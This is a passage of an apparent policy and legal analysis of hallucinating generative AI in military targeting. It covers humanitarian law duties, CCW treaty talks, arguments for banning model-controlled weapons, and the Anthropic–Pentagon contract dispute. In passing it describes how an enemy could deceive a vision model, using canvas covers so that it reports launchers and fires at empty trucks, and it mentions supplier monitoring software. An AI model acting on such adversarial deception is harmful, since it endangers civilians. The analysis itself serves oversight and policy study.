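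The information also has to be up to date, and the duty to gather it continues until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The duty therefore applies to an outdated database entry, like the one for the school in Minab, as well as to an invented departure. Blaming the software becomes a weaker excuse as hallucination becomes better known, because an officer who knows that language models invent facts can hardly call another invention unforeseeable.

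Suppose the warehouse does hold rocket motors. It can then be a lawful target even if the flour company works there too, but under the principle of proportionality, attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If there is a one in ten chance that the summary is wrong and that 30 people are on the night shift, the expected loss is three lives. A planner who trusted the summary would have put it at zero.

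No rule requires planners to do this multiplication, and the real number of workers will be either 0 or 30. But proportionality concerns expected harm, so a known error rate is more useful here than under the other duties. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, as the ICRC notes in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025. Planners must also consider foreseeable indirect harm, which for a flour store might include a shortage of bread.

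### Reviewing a program that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers need to know how the weapon behaves, but because they assess its normal or expected use, they don't have to show that it never fails. The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable enough for reviewers to anticipate how it will operate, but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

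Treaties can set numerical limits on failure. The 1996 landmine protocol, part of the UN convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, requires manufacturers to design mines scattered by aircraft or artillery so that no more than 10% fail to destroy themselves within 30 days and no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A manufacturer can test this by laying mines and counting how many remain intact and how many still work. A mine's timer works the same way wherever the mine lies, but a language model's error rate depends on the questions people ask it and on what the enemy has done to mislead it. In 1997 most states judged even these limits inadequate for mines that a person sets off, and banned those mines altogether.

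States also have to repeat a review when a change alters how a weapon functions. This rule is easy to apply to a missile with a new fuse. It is harder to apply to a generative model, because the vendor may replace the network every few months, a unit may add documents to the archive it searches, and someone may reword its standing instructions. Even new instructions can greatly change how a model behaves. GPT-5-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers when Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty. A legal reviewer who approved the model before such a change would know little about how it behaved afterwards.

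The Protocol binds only its parties. The United States and Turkey are not parties, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules. The ICRC considers reviews essential for every armed force but not enough on their own, partly because states disagree about what limits existing law places on autonomous weapons.

### Rules for weapons and rules for software

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons has worked for years on a common description of these weapons. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular types of arms. The December 2025 version of the group's *Rolling text* describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A language model that writes a target file does not engage the target,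 because an officer reads the file and a separate missile carries out the strike.

The description is based on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's meeting on 4 September 2026, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters. A drone that can attack without approval would therefore count as an autonomous weapon even if its makers intended it mainly for reconnaissance. But an armed force can keep a model outside the rules by giving it no means to fire, even if officers take only 20 seconds to approve each target it suggests.

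The ICRC's legal paper on autonomous weapons leaves out decision-support systems for the same reason. In its submission to the Secretary-General, however, the ICRC argues that states must include such software in Article 36 reviews when it is part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. For other software that informs decisions to use force or detain people, it recommends reviews at least as a matter of good practice. On this reading, Maven, which proposes targets and weapons, would need a legal review. The chatbot that misreported the Chinese ship's cargo is a harder case, because its buyers may not have expected an analyst's query to lead to an armed boarding.

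Without using the term "hallucination", the ICRC describes much of what makes it dangerous. An error in one system can spread through a whole planning process when other systems build on it. Training data may stop being representative once fighting starts, because each side tries to act in ways the other does not anticipate. Users under stress may defer to the output and become a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC therefore recommends the following for decision support:

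- Before deciding how to use a tool, armed forces should ask whether they should use one at all.
- Developers should test it against enemy deception and a realistic civilian population, and tell users if they have tested it only in simulation.
- Users should be able to challenge an output and see how current the underlying data are.
- Developers should test it again after a change, or when reviews of real operations show poor results.
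- Nobody should build it into the command and control of nuclear weapons, or let it feed targets directly to weapons that attack people autonomously.

None of these recommendations requires zero error. The ICRC wants outputs that are "sufficiently predictable and reliable" to help the user, with especially strict standards for decisions on force. It also accepts that such software can protect civilians, for instance by collecting public information on where they are. A tool could do this by looking for a flour company's current address before a strike, provided that nobody treated a failed search as evidence that the building was empty.

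American policy makes a similar division. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems but not software that merely advises. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate.

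Human Rights Watch reads the Pentagon's January 2026 AI memo as dropping the rule on human judgment. A directive normally stands until the department replaces or withdraws it, so a memo does not cancel one just by omitting a rule. The memo could still influence the officials who decide on approvals, since the department now rewards speed.

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to military AI in general, including software that only gives advice, but they are political commitments, not law. Under the reliability principle, each application should have a well-defined use and be tested for it. An officer who relied on an office chatbot's summary in a target file would be using the chatbot for a purpose it had not been tested for.

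### Unpredictability and hallucination

The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. The treaty would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also limit each weapon's operating time, area and number of strikes, and require that people supervise it and be able to switch it off.

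These limits follow from a very demanding reading of current law. The ICRC argues that because users of an autonomous weapon don't choose the individual target, they must ensure in advance that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, allowing for every reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances. If a drone misidentifies one vehicle in 1,000 and makes 100 attacks, the chance of at least one wrong target is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), a risk the commander can foresee. Taken literally, the ICRC's reading would prohibit the mission if such a mistake could hit a civilian vehicle.

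The proposed limits would greatly reduce the need for a very low error rate. If no civilians are in the area, a misidentified vehicle is unlikely to be a civilian bus. If the drone shuts down after an hour, less can change between the commander's assessment and a strike. These safeguards do not depend on an estimate of the software's error rate, which is a considerable advantage when testers have no representative cases from the next war.

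A weapon controlled by a language model would probably fall within the ICRC's first ban, since nobody can reliably predict which new picture will make the model report a launcher that isn't there. The ban doesn't fit exactly, partly because the ICRC is especially worried about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after an attack begins, and a typical language model's weights stay fixed in use. Some hallucinations are also predictable. If a model always labels vehicles under a certain canvas cover as fuel tankers, testers can discover this and tell users not to rely on the model for vehicles with that cover.

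Requiring explanations may also reduce accuracy. Suppose one system misidentifies 1 vehicle in 1,000 in trials but nobody can explain its choices, while another follows simple rules but misidentifies 1 in 100. A ban on unexplainable systems would leave only the second, which makes ten times as many errors. The ICRC could reply that the 1-in-1,000 figure holds only under trial conditions. That is a good reason to distrust the figure, but it applies to both systems and does not show that the explainable one is safer.

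In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres joined the ICRC in calling for both bans (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). They had asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", the autonomous targeting of people by machines (Al-Monitor, 2026). Their moral objection would remain even if the software never made a mistake.

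Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told the CCW experts in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons. Human Rights Watch warns of gaps in accountability. In the warehouse case, investigators would have to decide whether the fault lay with the officer who trusted the summary, the commander who set the pace, or the developers. The officer is the easiest to identify but may have had the least say over the time available.

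Research institutes have concentrated on how existing law applies. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm whose studies the ICRC cites, has examined what the law already permits and how much human involvement it requires. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has published a collection of battlefield scenarios, which Puscas (2026) presents as a reference for governments in *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Concrete scenarios are useful for considering hallucination because what counts as "adequately reliable" may differ between a warship at sea and a truck in a city.

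Until recently, UN talks covered only autonomous weapons, which UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications* (2025) calls an "important yet narrow field". Scholars made a similar point in a submission published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law. The General Assembly widened the discussion in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked states for their views. The Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), summarises their replies.

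The Netherlands started a parallel effort outside the UN in 2023 with a summit on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. A commission launched there published *Responsible by Design* (2025), which gives guidance on AI across the whole military domain. These broader discussions can cover the software that armed forces already use for intelligence and planning, which the treaty talks mostly cannot. So far, they have produced guidance and resolutions but no binding rules.

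### The text agreed in September 2026

The group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. A July draft contained most of the substance, and ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes through the draft's main provisions. The right-hand column applies them to a drone that uses a vision-language model to choose targets.

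| Paragraphs of the July draft | Main content | Consequence for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Describes a lethal autonomous weapon system | Covers the drone if it can choose and attack vehicles by itself |
| 31–34 | Prohibitions, including one on use where users cannot anticipate the effects and limit them as the law requires | Rules out a mission if nobody can say what the model might take for a launcher |
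| 36 | Human judgement and control, with specific measures | Requires more than a general promise that people remain responsible |
| 38–39 | Testing in realistic and varied conditions, and target identification that is adequately predictable and reliable | Makes a high score on everyday photographs insufficient |

The draft did not require zero error or state an error rate. The word "adequately" leaves each government to judge its own tests, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions from the same 1% failure rate.

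The ICRC called the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations but regretted that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and that it dropped an earlier limit on targets to objects that are military by nature. The loss of that limit matters more for hallucination. A description such as "tank" leaves less room for invention than "civilian truck carrying ammunition", which depends on a judgement about the cargo that a picture may not support.

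The chair's explanation of paragraph 25 also leaves a possible gap. The description covers a system that picks its own targets from a category such as missile launchers, but it treats cases where personnel have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, differently. A drone sent after five trucks that an officer has identified may therefore fall outside the description. If the trucks drive off and the model mistakes another convoy for them, the people in that convoy face the same danger as if the model had chosen the target from the start.

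Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, meeting transcript). In den Bosch told the same meeting that the final report still required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

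One change reordered a few words in paragraph 36. In another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, a government might have argued that software could exercise it.

### The Review Conference and the case against a treaty

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate. The parties instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will wait until the drafting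 is finished to decide whether it should be binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". It goes further than the previous mandate, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument, whatever its nature. But any state that opposes a binding protocol can block one again in 2028. The ICRC regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes.

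Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By the middle of the conference, it counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

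The opponents have different reasons:

- The United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.
- Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing case for preventive bans, and that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It considers human control important but wants each state to choose the form. At the Review Conference it also raised procedural objections.
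- Turkey, in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, accepted the experts' report only on the understanding that it created no new obligations and was not a step towards a treaty. It did not want the references to control to imply constant human supervision, or the report to require the sharing of source code or training data.

China welcomed the experts' report and said it supported developing rules within the convention, but it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate and did not say whether any resulting rules should be binding.

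Turkey's point about training data matters for legal reviews. Without access to the data, an outside reviewer cannot tell whether a model was trained on enough pictures of a particular launcher to recognise it, or has only learned that launchers usually stand near certain buildings. Developers have understandable commercial and security reasons for secrecy. But if a state buys a model from a company that shares neither the data nor the model's internal parameters, the state's own reviewers may have little evidence except test scores.

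Russia's claim that existing law is sufficient is partly right. The officer with the warehouse file already has a duty to verify the target, and failing to read the lease could breach that duty under existing law. But existing law does not settle how much testing a government must do before giving the officer such a model, or to whom it must show the results. The experts' text begins to address the question of testing for autonomous weapons. For decision support, the answer still depends on each government's policy.

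## The case for keeping generative AI out of weapons

Existing law largely lets each government decide whether a generative model may choose a target. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that governments should forbid this until researchers can predict when such models will hallucinate. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over a similar limit and who had the right to set it.

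### Cummings's four premises

In her 2025 position paper, Cummings wants governments to stop generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon, whether on board or from a distance. Her argument has four premises:

1. Developers cannot eradicate hallucinations.
2. Nobody can yet predict when they will occur.
3. Weapons operate under great uncertainty, where errors kill.
4. People cannot supervise a fast weapon closely enough to catch its errors.

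The ban would be temporary. Cummings asks for reliable ways to predict hallucinations, and a science of testing and certification with physical test ranges, before it is lifted, but she does not require a model that never hallucinates. She gives the example of a self-driving car, which could brighten its headlights in tunnels if shadows there made false detections more likely.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model reports nonexistent launchers in 100 of 10,000 pictures, and that 80 of those errors are among the 1,000 pictures taken in fog. A commander who never uses the model in fog cuts its error rate from 1% to about 0.2%, but can't tell which of the 9,000 clear pictures have the other 20 errors. If someone could predict each error individually, software could eliminate the errors by withholding those answers. Cummings seems to mean a weaker kind of prediction, which identifies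 the conditions where errors are more likely.

Predicting a model's errors is not enough on its own. If researchers knew that a model misidentified 8% of vehicles in all conditions, they could predict how often it would err, but it would still be unfit to fire a weapon. Certification would therefore also have to set a maximum error rate, which Cummings does not propose.

### What newer models change

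A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, so the first premise is too strong as stated. The premise is reasonable for a model that has to describe unfamiliar scenes and can seldom decline. Much of Cummings's other evidence comes from tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The newer results below come from different tests, so comparing them with the GPT-4 results gives only a rough measure of progress.

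| Evidence Cummings cites | Newer result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 planned successfully without help in about 12% of attempts | 97% of the best tool's options were usable in the Air Force's DASH 3 trial | A usable plan can still be aimed at the wrong building |
| GPT-4 succeeded in 10.3% of route-planning tasks, or 14.7% when researchers had it visualise the grid | A small model, with voting, made more than a million correct moves in a puzzle | The researchers supplied the strategy and every fact it needed |
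| Image generators scored 7.9–53.3% on spatial reasoning | The five best models answered 96–98% of easy questions, most of them with pictures | Misjudged positions, directions and paths caused 31% of wrong answers across the 18 models tested |
| Hallucination rates of 28.6% in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis | Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of hard factual questions wrongly | Models repeat some errors with full confidence |

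Her claim that generative AI struggles with mathematics is also out of date. These improvements weaken her general argument that such models cannot reason, but they do not show how often the models would misidentify targets.

The second premise also needs qualifying, because semantic entropy and probes can already predict some hallucinations. They do worse on errors that a model repeats and on unfamiliar kinds of question, which are common in war. Nobody can yet predict hallucinations well enough for a weapon, and this weaker premise is sufficient for Cummings's argument.

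She also bases her ranking of risks partly on non-determinism, and writes that neural networks give a different output every time they run, even on the same input. That is not generally true, because an operator can make a language model's answers repeatable. Repeatability would help testers, but it would not prevent errors, and a model that mistook a fuel tanker for a launcher would make the same mistake every time it ran on that input.

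Uncertainty is harder to remove. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English saying that it made baby milk. The US said that the sign was a ruse and that the plant made biological weapons, and Cummings notes that people still debate whether it was a legitimate target. A better model might list the possibilities more carefully, but that would not establish what the workers were making. Cummings accepts that AI could succeed in low-uncertainty tasks such as striking a building on a sunny day, but good weather would not have shown what this building was for.

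The fourth premise, that supervision is too slow, holds for a missile interceptor or the last seconds of a drone attack, but not for a target that planners choose two days ahead. Even at the pace of the Iran war, about 15 people could have given every target a 20-minute check. Cummings writes that generative AI is not ready for weapon systems "even as an assistive tool", so her ban may extend to software that only advises on targets, an extension that her argument about speed does not support.

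### Khlaaf's case against advice as well

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to generative AI in both weapons and decision support. She writes that the models fabricate outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", but does not say which test she means. The figure is about right for GPT-5 and Grok 4 on obscure facts, since each answered 49% of SimpleQA's questions correctly in February 2026. It is too low for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% on another hard test, and far too low for the best models on easy questions.

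Nobody can tell from Khlaaf's figure of 50% accuracy how often a model would invent a target. A model may decline some questions, so it may not have fabricated an answer every time it failed to give the right one. How good 50% accuracy is also depends on the task. It is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, but it would be impressive for naming the right radar out of a thousand.

Khlaaf's stronger argument is that a model too unreliable to fire a weapon is also too unreliable to advise on firing one. Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons but has supplied them for intelligence analysis and planning. Khlaaf replies that the only difference between the two uses is often a person who is likely to trust the machine too much.

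Khlaaf's conclusion follows only if review catches very little. Suppose a model invents one target in every 100. If reviewers catch nine out of ten invented targets, one in 1,000 recommendations is still false after review. If they have 20 seconds and see only the model's text, almost all the invented targets may get through. The argument is convincing for rushed reviews, but it doesn't rule out a system in which analysts reread the sources.

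### Comparing machines with people

People make mistakes too, so a fair test would compare a model with the staff it would replace. A human crew shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, and human reviewers left the Minab school on a target list. If a model misidentified half as many buildings as analysts do now, and nothing else changed, banning it would lead to more deaths.

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) rejects the common example of self-driving cars as machines that outperform people, because every company relies on remote staff to help its cars. She calls any claim that AI drives better than people false. The reliance on remote staff is a good reason not to credit the software alone, but the car and its remote staff together could still be safer than an ordinary driver.

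Her crash figures are also inconclusive, because they are shares of crashes, not crashes per mile. Other vehicles hit self-driving cars from behind in about 50% of the cars' crashes, compared with about 30% of crashes involving human drivers. But self-driving cars could crash a tenth as often as human drivers and still be hit from behind in half of their crashes. The cars' need for remote help is more relevant to weapons, because a drone may lose its radio link or have only seconds to act.

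A fair military comparison would test analysts and a model on the same past cases, whose correct answers investigators have since confirmed. It would also have to account for the number of strikes. Suppose analysts propose 50 targets a day and get 2% wrong, while software proposes 500 and gets 1% wrong. The software has half the error rate but produces five wrong targets a day instead of one.

Model errors also spread differently from human ones. A tired analyst may ruin one shift's work, but every copy of a model can misidentify the same kind of vehicle on the same day. Human errors can also be shared, as they were at Minab.

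### Putting a model behind fixed rules

Engineers can limit what a model can do. Suppose a conventional detector on a drone finds launchers, and ordinary software allows the drone to fire only within a set area and time. A vision-language model then examines each target and can only block an attack, for instance if it detects an ambulance. If it hallucinates an ambulance, the drone spares a real launcher, but it cannot start an attack by hallucinating a launcher.

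Cummings argues that a generative component is unacceptably likely to contribute to a bad outcome, even inside a larger control system. That seems too broad for a model that can only object to firing, at least on a drone hunting launchers. On a ship's missile defences, though, a mistaken objection could get the crew killed if it stopped the ship from intercepting a missile. Engineers might also let the detector raise more false alarms because they expect the model to catch them, which would remove much of the benefit of adding the model.

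Fixed rules give much less protection when the model chooses the targets. Software can reject coordinates outside the permitted area, but that check would not catch the error if the model mistook a tanker inside the area for a launcher.

### Opponents who accept no limits

Another objection is that a country that keeps generative AI out of its weapons may lose to one that doesn't. Cummings mentions reports that China is exploring generative AI for weapons. The objection is strongest when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, because the drone then has to select a target itself or abort the attack.

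But a drone does not need a generative model to pick out a vehicle. A conventional detector can also do it, and Cummings reports that most AI in today's weapons follows hand-written rules. Under a ban on generative AI, a military would therefore lose only the advantage such a model has over the best permitted alternative. That advantage may be small for finding a tank in a desert and larger for making sense of an unfamiliar street.

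An unreliable weapon can also help the enemy. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *The AI Danger In the Making* warns that AI open to foreign manipulation would undermine the security it is meant to improve. If an enemy learned which canvas covers fooled a model, it could make the model fire missiles at empty trucks.

### Learning from real use

Cummings gives the most attention to the objection that only real use exposes some faults. Engineers did not know how common phantom braking was until self-driving cars were on the roads. She accepts that developers probably cannot perfect a generative weapon system in simulation alone. The models need exposure to the real world to mature, but they are too unreliable to use without close supervision.

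She proposes physical test ranges, which governments and companies would pay for together, and a national research programme on hallucination. She rejects the approach taken with self-driving cars, in which the public bore much of the risk of testing. She points out that military drones had 30 years of development before their first deployment in 1995, while generative AI had no military development.

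Test ranges would reveal problems that a simulation might leave out, such as glare or dust on a lens. It is much harder to reproduce a city full of civilians or an enemy trying to deceive the system. An armed force could also run a model during real operations without acting on its output, record its recommendations, and compare them with what investigators later found. Its hallucinations would then hurt nobody, but investigators would often be unable to establish the truth.

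### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

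Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them in principle. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make its models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Like Cummings, Amodei wanted a limit that could be lifted later, but he did not say what error rate or other standard would justify lifting it. He also objected to mass surveillance, but better accuracy would not remove that objection.

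The Pentagon mainly argued about authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over his department. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied wanting weapons that operate without human involvement. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that those most accountable to the American people, not companies, should set the terms of war.

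This argument holds even if Amodei was right about reliability. The Pentagon could agree that Claude was unfit to fire a weapon and still insist on making that judgement itself after its own tests. The dispute may also have concerned only future uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence as of April that the department had put any leading AI model in an autonomous weapon.

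The Pentagon also said it feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a deployed model, or see what the military asked it. Anthropic's two limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, had accused the company of wanting an approval role in operations, and later explained that its leaders had said the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* quotes sworn testimony that Anthropic offered a clause stating that it had no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The clause would have ruled out interference in operations, but the department would still have needed Anthropic's consent for an exception if the two limits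 stayed.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since ruled differently under different laws. In August the California court set aside one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one. The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a supplier that openly enforced limits on its product (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

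Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. As of the latest reports, the case is still pending and the exclusion remains in force.

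OpenAI agreed to let the department use its system for "all lawful purposes". The contract, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". This may exclude very little, because the human judgement required by Directive 3000.09 need not mean manual control, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

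The limit could also move if the department changed its policy. OpenAI says the contract locks in current law, but Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that it apparently does not. The department must notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.

OpenAI also keeps its models in the cloud instead of installing them on devices such as drones, and runs software to check that users stay within its limits. Running only in the cloud is a serious obstacle for a weapon that must work without a radio link, but less of one for a weapon that stays connected. The checking software gives OpenAI more technical means to monitor how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic had.

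A supplier may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, which is a good reason to listen to its warnings. But a supplier's contract binds only its own customers, and a government can turn to a less demanding company. Reliability limits meant to apply to every supplier have to come from the government or lawmakers.

### Four possible policies

The table applies four policies to three uses of a generative model.

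| Policy | Drafting a target file | Objecting to a proposed strike | Deciding when a drone fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all use in targeting and weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ban limited to weapon control | Allowed | Allowed as advice to a person | Forbidden |
| Certification by task | Allowed after tests on such files | Allowed after tests of missed and false objections | Allowed only after much stricter tests |
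| Command responsibility | Commander decides | Commander decides | Commander decides |

A ban on all use of generative AI in targeting would prevent a model from inventing a fact in a target file, but it would also rule out using a model to search for signs of a school before a strike. Cummings favours strict testing over an outright ban on AI in weapons, because home devices and civilian aircraft can use the same technology. This is consistent with her 2025 paper, which covers only generative AI, a technology she still considers highly unsuitable for weapons. But civilian uses are a weak reason not to ban a military one, and the loss of useful checks is a better reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids chlorine as a weapon but allows towns to treat water with it.

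A ban limited to weapon control fits the evidence best for now. When a model fires a weapon, an error can kill immediately, nobody has time to check the sources, and testers cannot yet estimate how often an enemy could fool the model. The ban would not have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship. The ban would need a careful definition of control, or a force could avoid it by having an officer approve each of the model's choices in a few seconds. A workable rule would treat a model as controlling a weapon unless a person or a separate system checks the target against other evidence before the weapon fires.

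Certification by task suits decision support better. Each certificate could cover one version of a model for one job, such as identifying tanks in open desert by daylight, with a stricter error limit for target identification than for fuel calculations. Cummings wants "meaningful human certification" for weapons that are too fast for people to oversee. Proving that errors are very rare takes thousands of trials, and testers would have to repeat many of them for each new version. She reports that the US government has greatly reduced its AI testing staff, so certificates could become a formality.

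For weapon control, certification and Cummings's temporary ban are more similar than they appear, because both keep the model out of the weapon until it passes. Certifiers would need to predict the conditions in which the model fails before they could certify it.

Relying on command responsibility alone is the most flexible policy and the closest to current law. A commander often knows the area and the urgency better than a regulator. But while an officer can read a lease before approving a strike on a warehouse, they cannot tell by inspecting a neural network which picture will make it wrongly report a launcher. Punishing a commander afterwards does not supply the missing test results either. Commanders should remain responsible under any of these policies, but they also need limits tested beforehand.

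Congress could impose such limits without waiting for a treaty. As of April 2026 it had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including writing Directive 3000.09's requirements into law and restricting funds for particular uses. Congress could bar funding for the use of generative models in weapon control and review the restriction each year as test results came in.
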